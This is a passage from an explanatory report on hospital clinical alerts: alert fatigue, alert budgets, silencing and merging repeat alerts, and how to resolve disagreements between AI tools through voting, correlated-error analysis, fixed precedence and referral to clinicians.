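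The second column of figures is the easiest to get wrong, because vendors and researchers often count patients instead of alerts. A sepsis predictor that recalculates every 15 minutes can send up to 96 false alerts a day about the same patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that 14.5% of the model's alerts were correct when counted once per hospital stay, but only about 4% when counted per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

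Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, use a better unit, alerts per patient-day, which can be added across tools. They built a learned model called P-WIN for a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia to predict emergencies such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube. On records from 2021 and 2022, it warned of 80% of these events at 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit.

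An emergency department should estimate the number of alerts in its busiest hour as well as in its average shift, because several predictors may receive their first data on a new patient at about the same time. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts were most frequent just after admission at all four health systems they studied.

### How people respond as alerts accumulate

Dismissing an alert takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a health system where hospital staff received 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or less than five seconds each. The bigger concern is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts stop giving them proper attention.

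Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separated two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, in which a clinician has too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. The second is desensitisation, in which a clinician who sees the same alert repeatedly gradually stops responding to it. A hospital could treat overload by removing uninformative alerts, whereas desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

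Researchers examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Simple rules generated all of these alerts. If overload led clinicians to dismiss alerts, those with more alerts, more complex patients or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a newly introduced reminder should have peaked early and then declined.

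The results mostly fit overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Taken literally, the 30% figure means that a fourth reminder lowers the total number accepted. If clinicians accept a share *a* of three reminders, the total is 3*a*, but with four it is 4 × 0.7*a*, or 2.8*a*. However, the study compared different clinicians and did not change the number of alerts that anyone received.

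Its test of desensitisation was much weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, and one of them, for the flu vaccine, showed an early peak followed by a fall. The researchers suspect that patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior doctors in Australia did describe it. Some of the 20 people interviewed said that they paid attention again after making a mistake, then went back to clicking through alerts. These are volunteers' recollections, but the earlier study had little chance of detecting the pattern they describe.

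Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders. If all alerts competed for the same limited attention, these clinicians should have been less likely to accept reminders. The researchers suspect the result arose because patients who take many drugs trigger more warnings and may also need more of the recommended care. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that each alert from a new tool cuts the response to every existing tool by 30%.

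Later studies also find that response falls as alerts accumulate. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined a rule-based alert at NYU Langone that urged clinicians to ease diabetes treatment for patients aged 75 and over. The alert appeared 66,634 times. Each additional alert in the same visit roughly halved the odds that the clinician acted on it (odds ratio 0.469). The abstract gives this ratio as 0.684, but in the results that number describes whether clinicians left a comment. Clinicians acted through the alert in only 54 of about 39,700 visits, so the estimate rests on very few cases.

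*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports the same pattern for warnings about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, and offers an explanation other than fatigue. Many of the warnings concerned patients who had already taken the drug without trouble, so doctors had good reason to ignore them.

Almost all the evidence on how people respond to alerts comes from simple rules. Mehta and colleagues and Järlevi and colleagues tested learned models on old records, so nobody could respond to the alerts. People could respond differently to learned models, because a doctor can usually see why a rule fired and whether it applies, while the reason behind a risk score may be hard to see. None of these studies switched on a second learned model and measured how responses to the first changed, which is what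 a hospital adding a tool would most like to know.

### What overrides do and do not measure

Most research on alert fatigue counts overrides, which are alerts that a clinician dismisses without following the recommendation. But many overrides are correct. If 4% of a tool's alerts are right, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 96% of them.

Plenty of evidence supports the objection. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, but in 650 of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They may not have done what they said, but these are sensible responses to one high reading. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital told Khan and Schnipper about allergy warnings for drugs that the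 patient had already taken several times during the same stay. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) found alerts that reached the wrong person, such as an outpatient clinician who had only opened a hospital patient's record.

A fall in the override rate can be just as misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose that pharmacists overrode 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention to alerts than before. Removing those alerts would still be worthwhile because it would halve the interruptions.

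An override rate therefore cannot measure how tired of alerts people are. A better test is whether they dismiss more *correct* alerts when they receive many others. Ancker and colleagues describe a chart review that came close to this test. Experts identified which overrides of drug-interaction warnings were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from alert stacking than any overall override rate, although it comes from a single review of rule-based warnings.

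A hospital could do something similar by having clinicians review a sample of alerts each month, mark those that deserved action, and compare the responses to those alerts on quiet and busy shifts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) recommends also tracking how many alerts each role receives, how quickly people respond, why they override alerts, and whether patients come to harm afterwards. It advises keeping software alerts separate from bedside monitor alarms, because a loose sensor and a poorly chosen risk threshold need different people to fix them.

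Asking staff directly about their experience of alerts also helps. Some doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues dismissed certain alerts within moments but still found them useful as reminders. Others read every alert carefully and found that exhausting. An override count would make the first group look more fatigued than the second.

### Setting an alert budget

A hospital can decide in advance how many alerts a person or unit should receive and set the tools' thresholds to fit. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit in which a tool scores each patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day, and if 20% of alerts are correct, about five of the six are wrong. Suppose the staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be correct. The tool may then flag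 no more than 1.7% of scores (2/120). If it cannot meet both conditions, the unit should not switch it on.

When several tools send alerts to the same person, the alert budget should be set for that person rather than for each tool. Three vendors could each promise no more than two alerts a day, and a nurse could still get six. Using the budget to choose alert thresholds is also safer than enforcing it as a daily cap, because a cap of two would hide the third emergency in a day.

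Raising a threshold leads to fewer alerts but more missed cases. Mehta and colleagues measured this trade-off for P-WIN by plotting alerts per patient-day against the share of events that had a warning in the previous 24 hours.

| Alerts per patient-day | Alerts per 12-hour shift in 100 beds | Events with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 80% |

Increasing P-WIN's alerts from 1.5 to 5 a shift catches another 28 events in every 100, but going from 5 to 10 catches only 14 more. If another tool could prevent more harm with those last five alerts, the unit should raise P-WIN's threshold and give the alerts to that tool. Comparing the tools requires data on how many events each one catches at different numbers of alerts, and a judgement about how much harm each kind of warning can prevent.

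A hospital should be wary of any claim about fewer alerts that doesn't also say how many deteriorating patients the remaining alerts catch. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) reports that filters cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5, but the study could not establish whether the remaining alerts still caught patients who were getting worse. A threshold can also be far too high. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that the fixed threshold in an earlier version of its system caught only 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

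### Two warning systems on the same children

Sometimes the best way to keep alerts within a set limit is to switch a tool off. To justify that, a hospital needs to know what the tool catches that the others miss. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected such data in *P-WIN deployment*. For 90 days, they ran P-WIN on live records in the Philadelphia unit without showing staff its alerts. They compared it on the same patients with an older rule-based warning tool and with predictions staff made at meetings every 12 hours.

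P-WIN warned of 73% of the 99 events between 1 and 24 hours ahead. The rule-based tool did so for 39% and the staff meetings for 23%, although the staff were also watching for a wider range of problems. Only 4% of P-WIN's alerts and 3% of the rule-based tool's were correct, compared with 10% of the staff's predictions.

P-WIN produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day and the older tool 0.12, so running both would produce about 0.33, over 50% more than P-WIN alone. Counting each type of event separately, the researchers found 139 events. P-WIN missed 12 that either the older tool or the staff had caught. The older tool would therefore add many alerts but catch at most 12 more events, some of which the staff would have noticed anyway. Based on these numbers, the unit should probably retire the older tool once P-WIN goes live. The researchers did not report how often the two systems raised false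 alerts about the same child, so the number of children affected by at least one false alert is unknown.

Two alert systems for the same hazard can both be useful if they reach different people at different moments. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions* (2024) studied rule-based warnings about taking certain antimicrobial drugs together with products that contain metals. One warning appeared when a doctor ordered the drugs and another when the pharmacy prepared them. The first reduced the number of risky orders, although many doctors evidently overrode it. The second led pharmacists to query more of the risky orders that remained.

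### Silencing repeats and merging alerts

A refractory period is a set time after an alert during which the tool cannot send another about the same patient. Wong and colleagues' version lasts eight hours, and P-WIN's lasts 12. This is the easiest remedy, since many alerts are repeats. Ancker and colleagues found that repeats for the same patient within a year made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of drug warnings. Some warnings could be silenced for much longer. Doctors more readily accepted the painkiller warnings after a long gap between prescriptions, so the study of those warnings suggests a "snooze" of about a year.

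Silencing repeat alerts is riskier when a patient may deteriorate within hours. Mehta and colleagues compared no refractory period (a silent period after each alert) with periods of 12 and 24 hours, but their measure could easily miss the harm because it counted an event as caught if any alert had come in the previous 24 hours. With a 24-hour silent period, a child could trigger one alert and get steadily worse for 23 hours without another, and the event would still count as caught. In the live test, some children triggered an alert at nearly every opportunity for three days before their first emergency. Staff who had already checked such a child several times might reasonably pay less attention to the next alert, even if it was the important one. A sensible compromise is to allow another alert during the silent period if the patient's risk rises sharply.

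A refractory period in one product does not silence alerts from another. A hospital could apply one shared period to all its tools, but this makes sense only for tools that warn of the same problem. If a sepsis alert silenced the kidney predictor for 12 hours, the doctor might get no warning before giving an antibiotic that damages the kidneys.

Alerts can also be merged instead of silenced. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* describes a system that produced about 12 alerts for each true positive when its developers set it to catch 90% of dangerous periods. Grouping repeated alarms into one continuing episode cut the number of alerts roughly tenfold. *Diagnostic Imaging* proposes a single "consolidator" for each part of the body, which would combine the findings of every algorithm and show only those relevant to the patient. Its output would be easier to read, but the consolidator, like the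 AI "chief resident", would be one more tool to validate. The article acknowledges that the consolidator would need access to the algorithms' internal data and an update whenever one of them changed. It would also need rules for combining contradictory outputs.

### Ranking alerts and sending them to the right person

Only some alerts need to interrupt people. Doctors told Khan and Schnipper that serious warnings should stop them, while less urgent ones could appear as flags or arrive in a batch when they had time. Tweedy and colleagues propose a similar scheme for P-WIN because they accept that alerts with a 4% chance of being correct may be too unreliable to interrupt anyone. Staff would see moderate scores on a display or discuss them at regular meetings, and only the highest scores would trigger an active notification.

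The drawback of quieter alerts is that people overlook them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that passive displays can make a prediction less visible and less useful, and the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed missed mostly passive alerts. A hospital that moves an alert to a lower tier should therefore expect it to catch fewer cases. Tiers also need a common scale. One vendor's "high risk" may mean a 10% chance of sepsis and another's a 50% chance of kidney injury, so someone at the hospital has to decide which alerts belong in the top tier.

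Many alerts would be more useful to someone else. In 125 of their 764 comments on NYU Langone's diabetes alert, clinicians wrote that another clinician was managing the patient's diabetes. A doctor in Khan and Schnipper's study asked why an alert about missing antiseptic wipes couldn't go to a nurse. Redirecting that alert may be right, but the nurse would then have to handle it and may already be receiving alerts from other tools. The hospital should recalculate both people's alert totals before it redirects any alert.

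A hospital can also put a team between the tools and the doctors. *The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records* (Emmanuel and Torres, 2018) describes a Florida children's hospital where paramedics in a central room watched four kinds of rule-based alert around the clock and contacted a doctor only when a patient met set criteria. Over five months, 244 alerts reached doctors, fewer than two a day for a 100-bed hospital. Only 29 led to a new test or treatment within two hours.

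The results differed greatly between the four types. Doctors took new action after 15 of 55 alerts about infected central lines (tubes placed in large veins), but after only 8 of 152 about general deterioration. Many of the deteriorating children had breathing problems that their doctors were already treating. Deterioration alerts made up 62% of the volume and rarely changed anything, which would not have been clear from the overall figure of 12%. The arrangement needs paramedics on duty day and night, and it helps only if they have the authority to dismiss alerts.

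Hospitals find it much harder to remove alerts than to add them. Committee members and technical staff told Khan and Schnipper that their colleagues feared missing a case more than sending too many alerts, often asked for a pop-up after a safety incident, and seldom checked six months later whether it had worked. Changing an alert could take months. An information systems specialist considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The study included only 22 people at one hospital, but it helps explain how alerts accumulate even when each request is reasonable. It would help if each new alert expired after six months unless its owner could show what it had caught and how many times it had fired.

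## Deciding what to do when tools disagree

Even if the emergency doctor receives only a few alerts, two of them may contradict each other. The right response depends on why they disagree. The tools may give opposite answers to the same question, or they may answer different questions correctly but with answers that call for incompatible actions. They may also seem to conflict only because they use different thresholds, definitions or data.

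### Finding out why two tools disagree

Conflicts that are only apparent are the easiest to rule out. For example, two sepsis predictors might both put a patient's risk at 30%, but one sends an alert above 20% and the other above 50%. The doctor gets an alert from only the first, although the tools agree. Comparing the risk scores reveals this if both tools are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients with a score of 30% have sepsis. One tool may also have run before a new blood result arrived and the other after it. Running both again on the same data removes that difference.

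Differences in definition are harder to notice. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) put four hospital decisions to six language models. In one, a man recovering from pneumonia wanted to go home, but his creatinine had risen overnight from 1.6 to 1.85 milligrams per decilitre. Three models favoured discharge and three favoured another day in hospital, partly because they disagreed about whether this might be acute kidney injury. A widely used definition requires a rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours. His was 0.25, and one model consistently misapplied the definition. Correcting that model would not end the disagreement, because a doctor could accept the definition and still want to monitor a rise just short of the threshold.

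Some models also gave inconsistent answers. Each model received each case five times, and sometimes a model's recommendation changed in two of the five attempts. It is therefore worth repeating the question before concluding that two language models disagree.

If two tools still differ after these checks, the next question is whether both could be right. When one bleed detector flags a scan and another clears it, one of them must be wrong, and a radiologist or a follow-up scan can usually show which. But a tool that flags sepsis and another that flags heart failure can both be right, because a patient can have both conditions. A common starting dose of fluid for sepsis is 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult, while a doctor may limit a patient with heart failure to 1.5 litres a day. More evidence about either diagnosis will not remove this conflict, and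 a compromise amount could be too little for the infection and too much for the heart.

| Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent conflict | It disappears when both tools use the same data, definition and threshold | Correcting the settings or the display |
| Opposite answers | Both tools answer the same question and cannot both be right | More evidence, or a rule for combining the answers |
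| Incompatible actions | Both tools can be right, but nobody can follow both recommendations | A treatment plan that weighs both risks |

### Acting on either alert or only on both

For opposite answers to one question, the simplest rules are to act if either tool flags the patient, or to act only if both do. Suppose each tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 5% of patients have the condition, and the tools' errors are independent. Under the "either" rule, a case goes unnoticed only if both tools miss it, and a healthy patient avoids a false alarm only if both tools stay silent:

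sensitivity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 99%

specificity = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

Under the "both" rule, the tools must both catch a case, and a false alarm requires both to make the same mistake:

sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

specificity = 1 − (0.05 × 0.05) = 99.75%

For 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the condition, the results are:

| Rule | Cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts correct |
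|---|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Either tool flags | 49.5 | 92.6 | 35% |
| Both tools flag | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

The two rules differ only in how they handle patients whom exactly one tool flags. About 99 patients are in this group, 9 with the condition and 90 without, so each has roughly a 9% chance of having it. Acting on a single flag is worthwhile if the benefit of treating one real case is more than ten times the harm of treating one patient unnecessarily. This is easily true of a second look at a scan, but usually not of major surgery. Between those extremes, a hospital can order another test when the tools disagree.

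Many hospitals also follow the "either" rule when they use AI beside a doctor. In the Stockholm comparison of bleed detectors, Järlevi and colleagues found that each of the 24 bleeds missed by the first radiologist was flagged by at least one product.

### When tools make the same mistakes

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independent errors. If each tool misses a share *m* of cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 for unrelated misses, 1 for identical ones), then:

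chance that both miss a case = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With *m* at 10% and ρ at 0.4, both tools miss the same case 4.6% of the time instead of 1%. The same formula works for false alarms, and the next table applies it to both kinds of error.

| Correlation of errors | "Either" rule: sensitivity | "Either" rule: alerts correct | "Both" rule: sensitivity | "Both" rule: alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
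| 0 | 99% | 35% | 81% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 95.4% | 39% | 84.6% | 67% |
| 1 | 90% | 49% | 90% | 49% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the "either" rule keeps a little over half of its extra sensitivity. The correlation does more harm to the "both" rule, raising its false alarms from 2.4 to about 20 per 1,000 patients. A doctor who trusts double alerts would then be wrong about one time in three. The number of patients about whom the tools disagree falls from 99 to 60, but much of the added agreement consists of shared mistakes that nobody has a reason to check.

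Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get less diversity than expected. Still, the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and better models get fewer questions wrong.

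Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated such overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

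effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar models joined the panel. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. Some of these items are ambiguous, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

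A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model on harder factual questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Including several versions of the same product can make a vote even less accurate. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On 2.5% of the questions in its main test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

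Measuring each pair of tools isn't enough to predict how a larger group will perform. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions. Model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. All three miss question 1, so no method of choosing among their answers can score above 75%, and a majority vote scores 75%. If C instead misses questions 2 and 3, each pair still shares exactly one mistake, but all three models never miss the same question. Someone who always picked a correct model for each question would now score 100%, while a majority vote would score 25%.

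Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this limit. If all the models get the same share β of questions wrong, no vote or other method that selects one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but a hospital can measure β for its own tools with any set of cases with known answers, and it needs to do so before paying for a system that combines them.

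Choosing models that fail differently helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared voting groups selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. On the tenth, a very hard exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. For a medical tool, leaving a question unanswered may be good if a person then looks at it.

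These results concern language models, and the errors of two sepsis predictors may be more strongly or more weakly correlated. If both predictors read the same creatinine value, an error in that value will probably affect both. Before testing, it is safest to assume that the true result lies between the first and last rows of the correlation table.

### How people use a second opinion

A hospital can instead show both answers and let the doctor decide. This works only if people can tell which answer is right, and the experiments give little reason to assume they can.

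*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a recommendation on each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's judgement of each review. Depending on the group, this second opinion agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews. The researchers measured over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

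Second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people followed the AI less often whether or not it was right. In the group whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. That looks like a good trade until one remembers that the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

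change in accuracy ≈ (0.25 × 12) − (0.75 × 6) = −1.5 percentage points

At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. A second opinion can reduce accuracy more when the first tool is more accurate.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, used the same second opinions, but some people were told that the opinions came from another AI model. The label made little difference. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

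In the third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion, but most never did. Among 31 people who did ask, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without that option. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. The result is promising, but the group was small and had chosen to ask, and the benefit did not appear when second opinions often disagreed with the AI.

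Agreement between tools can mislead people too. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. People made better decisions with three models than with one on two of the three tasks, and five did no better than three. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three models opposed them, but 60% of the time when one model dissented. When five models split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve decisions.

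In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with an AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. To isolate the effect of agreement, they kept the system's accuracy at 75% whether or not its two assessments matched. Seeing the assessments match made people follow the system more often, but seeing them conflict did not change their decisions. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that disagreement reduced reliance and agreement did not increase it. The studies' tasks and displays differed too much to show why the results diverged, but neither study found that people used disagreement to separate good advice from bad.

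Doctors have more knowledge to draw on, and in some settings they use it well. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the advice would have led them to choose it in 31.8%. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%, so making advice less prescriptive does not necessarily make it safer.

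People can also give too much weight to how a tool presents its advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice included a citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. If two tools disagree and only one provides citations, a doctor may well side with it even when it is wrong.

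Experience may not correct such habits. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into more and less responsive groups. The groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though they saw the result of each treatment.

All three of these studies gave doctors advice from one AI system. Research on displays with several AI agents has mostly collected clinicians' opinions. Seven of the eight clinicians in *Within the MDT Room* (2026) thought it valuable to see where agents disagreed, but found the disagreements hard to spot in a fast stream of text. A direct test would give doctors two validated tools that contradict each other and record which treatment the patient receives.

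### Fixed precedence in the cockpit

Pilots often have no time to weigh two warnings, so aircraft designers rank them in advance. A modern airliner has separate systems that warn of terrain, other aircraft and wind shear (a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft down). In a typical ranking, a warning that the aircraft has already entered wind shear comes first, then an urgent terrain warning, then an instruction to avoid another aircraft. When a higher-ranked warning is active, the collision-avoidance system stops giving spoken instructions to climb or descend. It also does not tell pilots to descend when they are close to the ground.

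It makes sense for terrain warnings to take priority over collision-avoidance instructions because another aircraft can also move to avoid a collision. Collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. This protects them only if both crews follow their instructions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed the crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept following the controller. The Boeing crew followed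 their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller could not see the two systems' instructions and repeated his order to descend. German investigators found that the rules for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. Designers had ranked the automatic warnings, but the rules did not make it equally clear to crews at every airline whether to obey the system or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, revised its procedures to require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise. A controller who learns that a crew is following such an instruction must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

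Hospitals can use a fixed order of priority for some conflicts. A confirmed severe penicillin allergy should block an automatic suggestion of penicillin, and everyone who handles the prescription should know that it does. But most medical conflicts, including the one over fluid, have no single right order. If the nurse follows the sepsis alert while the doctor follows the heart-failure alert, they will be acting on conflicting instructions, as the pilots at Überlingen did, though the consequences will be slower.

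### Detecting incompatible treatments before anyone sees them

Patients with several diseases have long faced conflicting treatments, because doctors usually write guidelines for one disease at a time. Researchers have built software that merges these guidelines and checks for conflicts before making recommendations. Experts first translate each guideline into a form a computer can interpret, with explicit conditions, actions and goals, and label each action with details such as the type of drug and its intended effect. The software then loads the guidelines that apply to a patient and searches for incompatible actions, such as prescribing two drugs that interact, or giving one treatment that adds fluid and another that removes it. It then looks for a plan that avoids the conflict and meets as many of the goals as possible.

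*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes cases that such software should handle. A 76-year-old woman took aspirin to prevent a stroke, and it gave her an ulcer. The drug she then needed to reduce stomach acid worsened her osteoporosis. The preferred solution was to replace aspirin with clopidogrel, which serves the same purpose with less risk of an ulcer, and to stop the acid-reducing drug. Another patient took warfarin to prevent blood clots and needed an antibiotic that interacts with it. Her doctor could choose a different antibiotic, or reduce the warfarin by 10–20% and check her clotting within days. A third patient needed surgery two months after receiving a stent, a tube that keeps an artery open. The plan was to stop one of his anti-clotting drugs five days before the operation, use a short-acting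 substitute until shortly before surgery, and restart the original soon afterwards.

The same approach could help when a patient has both sepsis and heart failure. Instead of two alerts, the doctor would see one message describing the conflict and listing options, such as giving small doses of fluid with a check after each, or starting a drug to raise blood pressure earlier. The software could not determine how much fluid this patient's heart can handle, but it would keep the doctor from acting on one alert without knowing about the other.

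Wu and colleagues note that three established systems for merging guidelines, GLARE-SSCPM, CIG-IntO and GoCom, need experts to label the guidelines or write rules by hand, which limits how many diseases they can cover. The knowledge also goes out of date. For the woman with the ulcer, the researchers accepted plans that kept the acid-reducing drug, because newer guidelines recommend continuing it.

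They then tested whether language models could resolve the conflicts without hand-written rules. One agent played a general practitioner and could call in specialist agents, which debated each conflict for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a mediator agent proposed a compromise. On four cases, a single agent did as well as the team. The best models addressed every clinical goal, but their plans were incomplete, and some models added unnecessary drugs that created new conflicts. The test used only four cases and models from 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show how current models would perform. For now, it seems sensible to write rules by hand for the few pairs of treatments that a hospital's map marks as dangerous, and to use language models to suggest further pairs for experts to check.

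### Choosing between a ranking, a vote, another model and a person

| Method | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | There is little time and one order is right in almost every case | The right order depends on the patient, or people follow different orders |
| Voting | Several tools answer the same question and make different mistakes | The tools share errors, or both sides are right and the actions conflict |
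| A third model as arbiter | It has information that the other tools lack | It shares their errors or adopts whichever view it sees |
| Referral to a person | The decision depends on the patient's circumstances and there is time to think | Referrals are too frequent, or the person has no evidence beyond the two outputs |

When two tools disagree, asking a third model to arbitrate only adds another vote if that model has the same information. Chen gave a language model a summary of the strengths of 15 models and asked it to choose which one should answer each question. It chose the model with the best overall score every time, so it added nothing. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* reports that a council of AI models answering medical exam questions reached a correct consensus only when at least one member had started with the right answer.

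An arbiter may also copy one of the views it is supposed to judge. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases. When the models were shown a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, the share of answers that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro. Models might respond differently to another tool's output than to a clinician's opinion, but a hospital should check this before using a model as an arbiter. The hospital can also have the arbiter record its own answer from the patient's data before it sees the other answers.

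When tools recommend incompatible treatments, the best default is to refer the choice to a person, because it depends on facts and preferences that both tools may lack. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends showing clinicians any conflict that agents leave unresolved, instead of making the agents appear to agree. It also warns that an agent adds little support for an earlier interpretation by merely repeating it.

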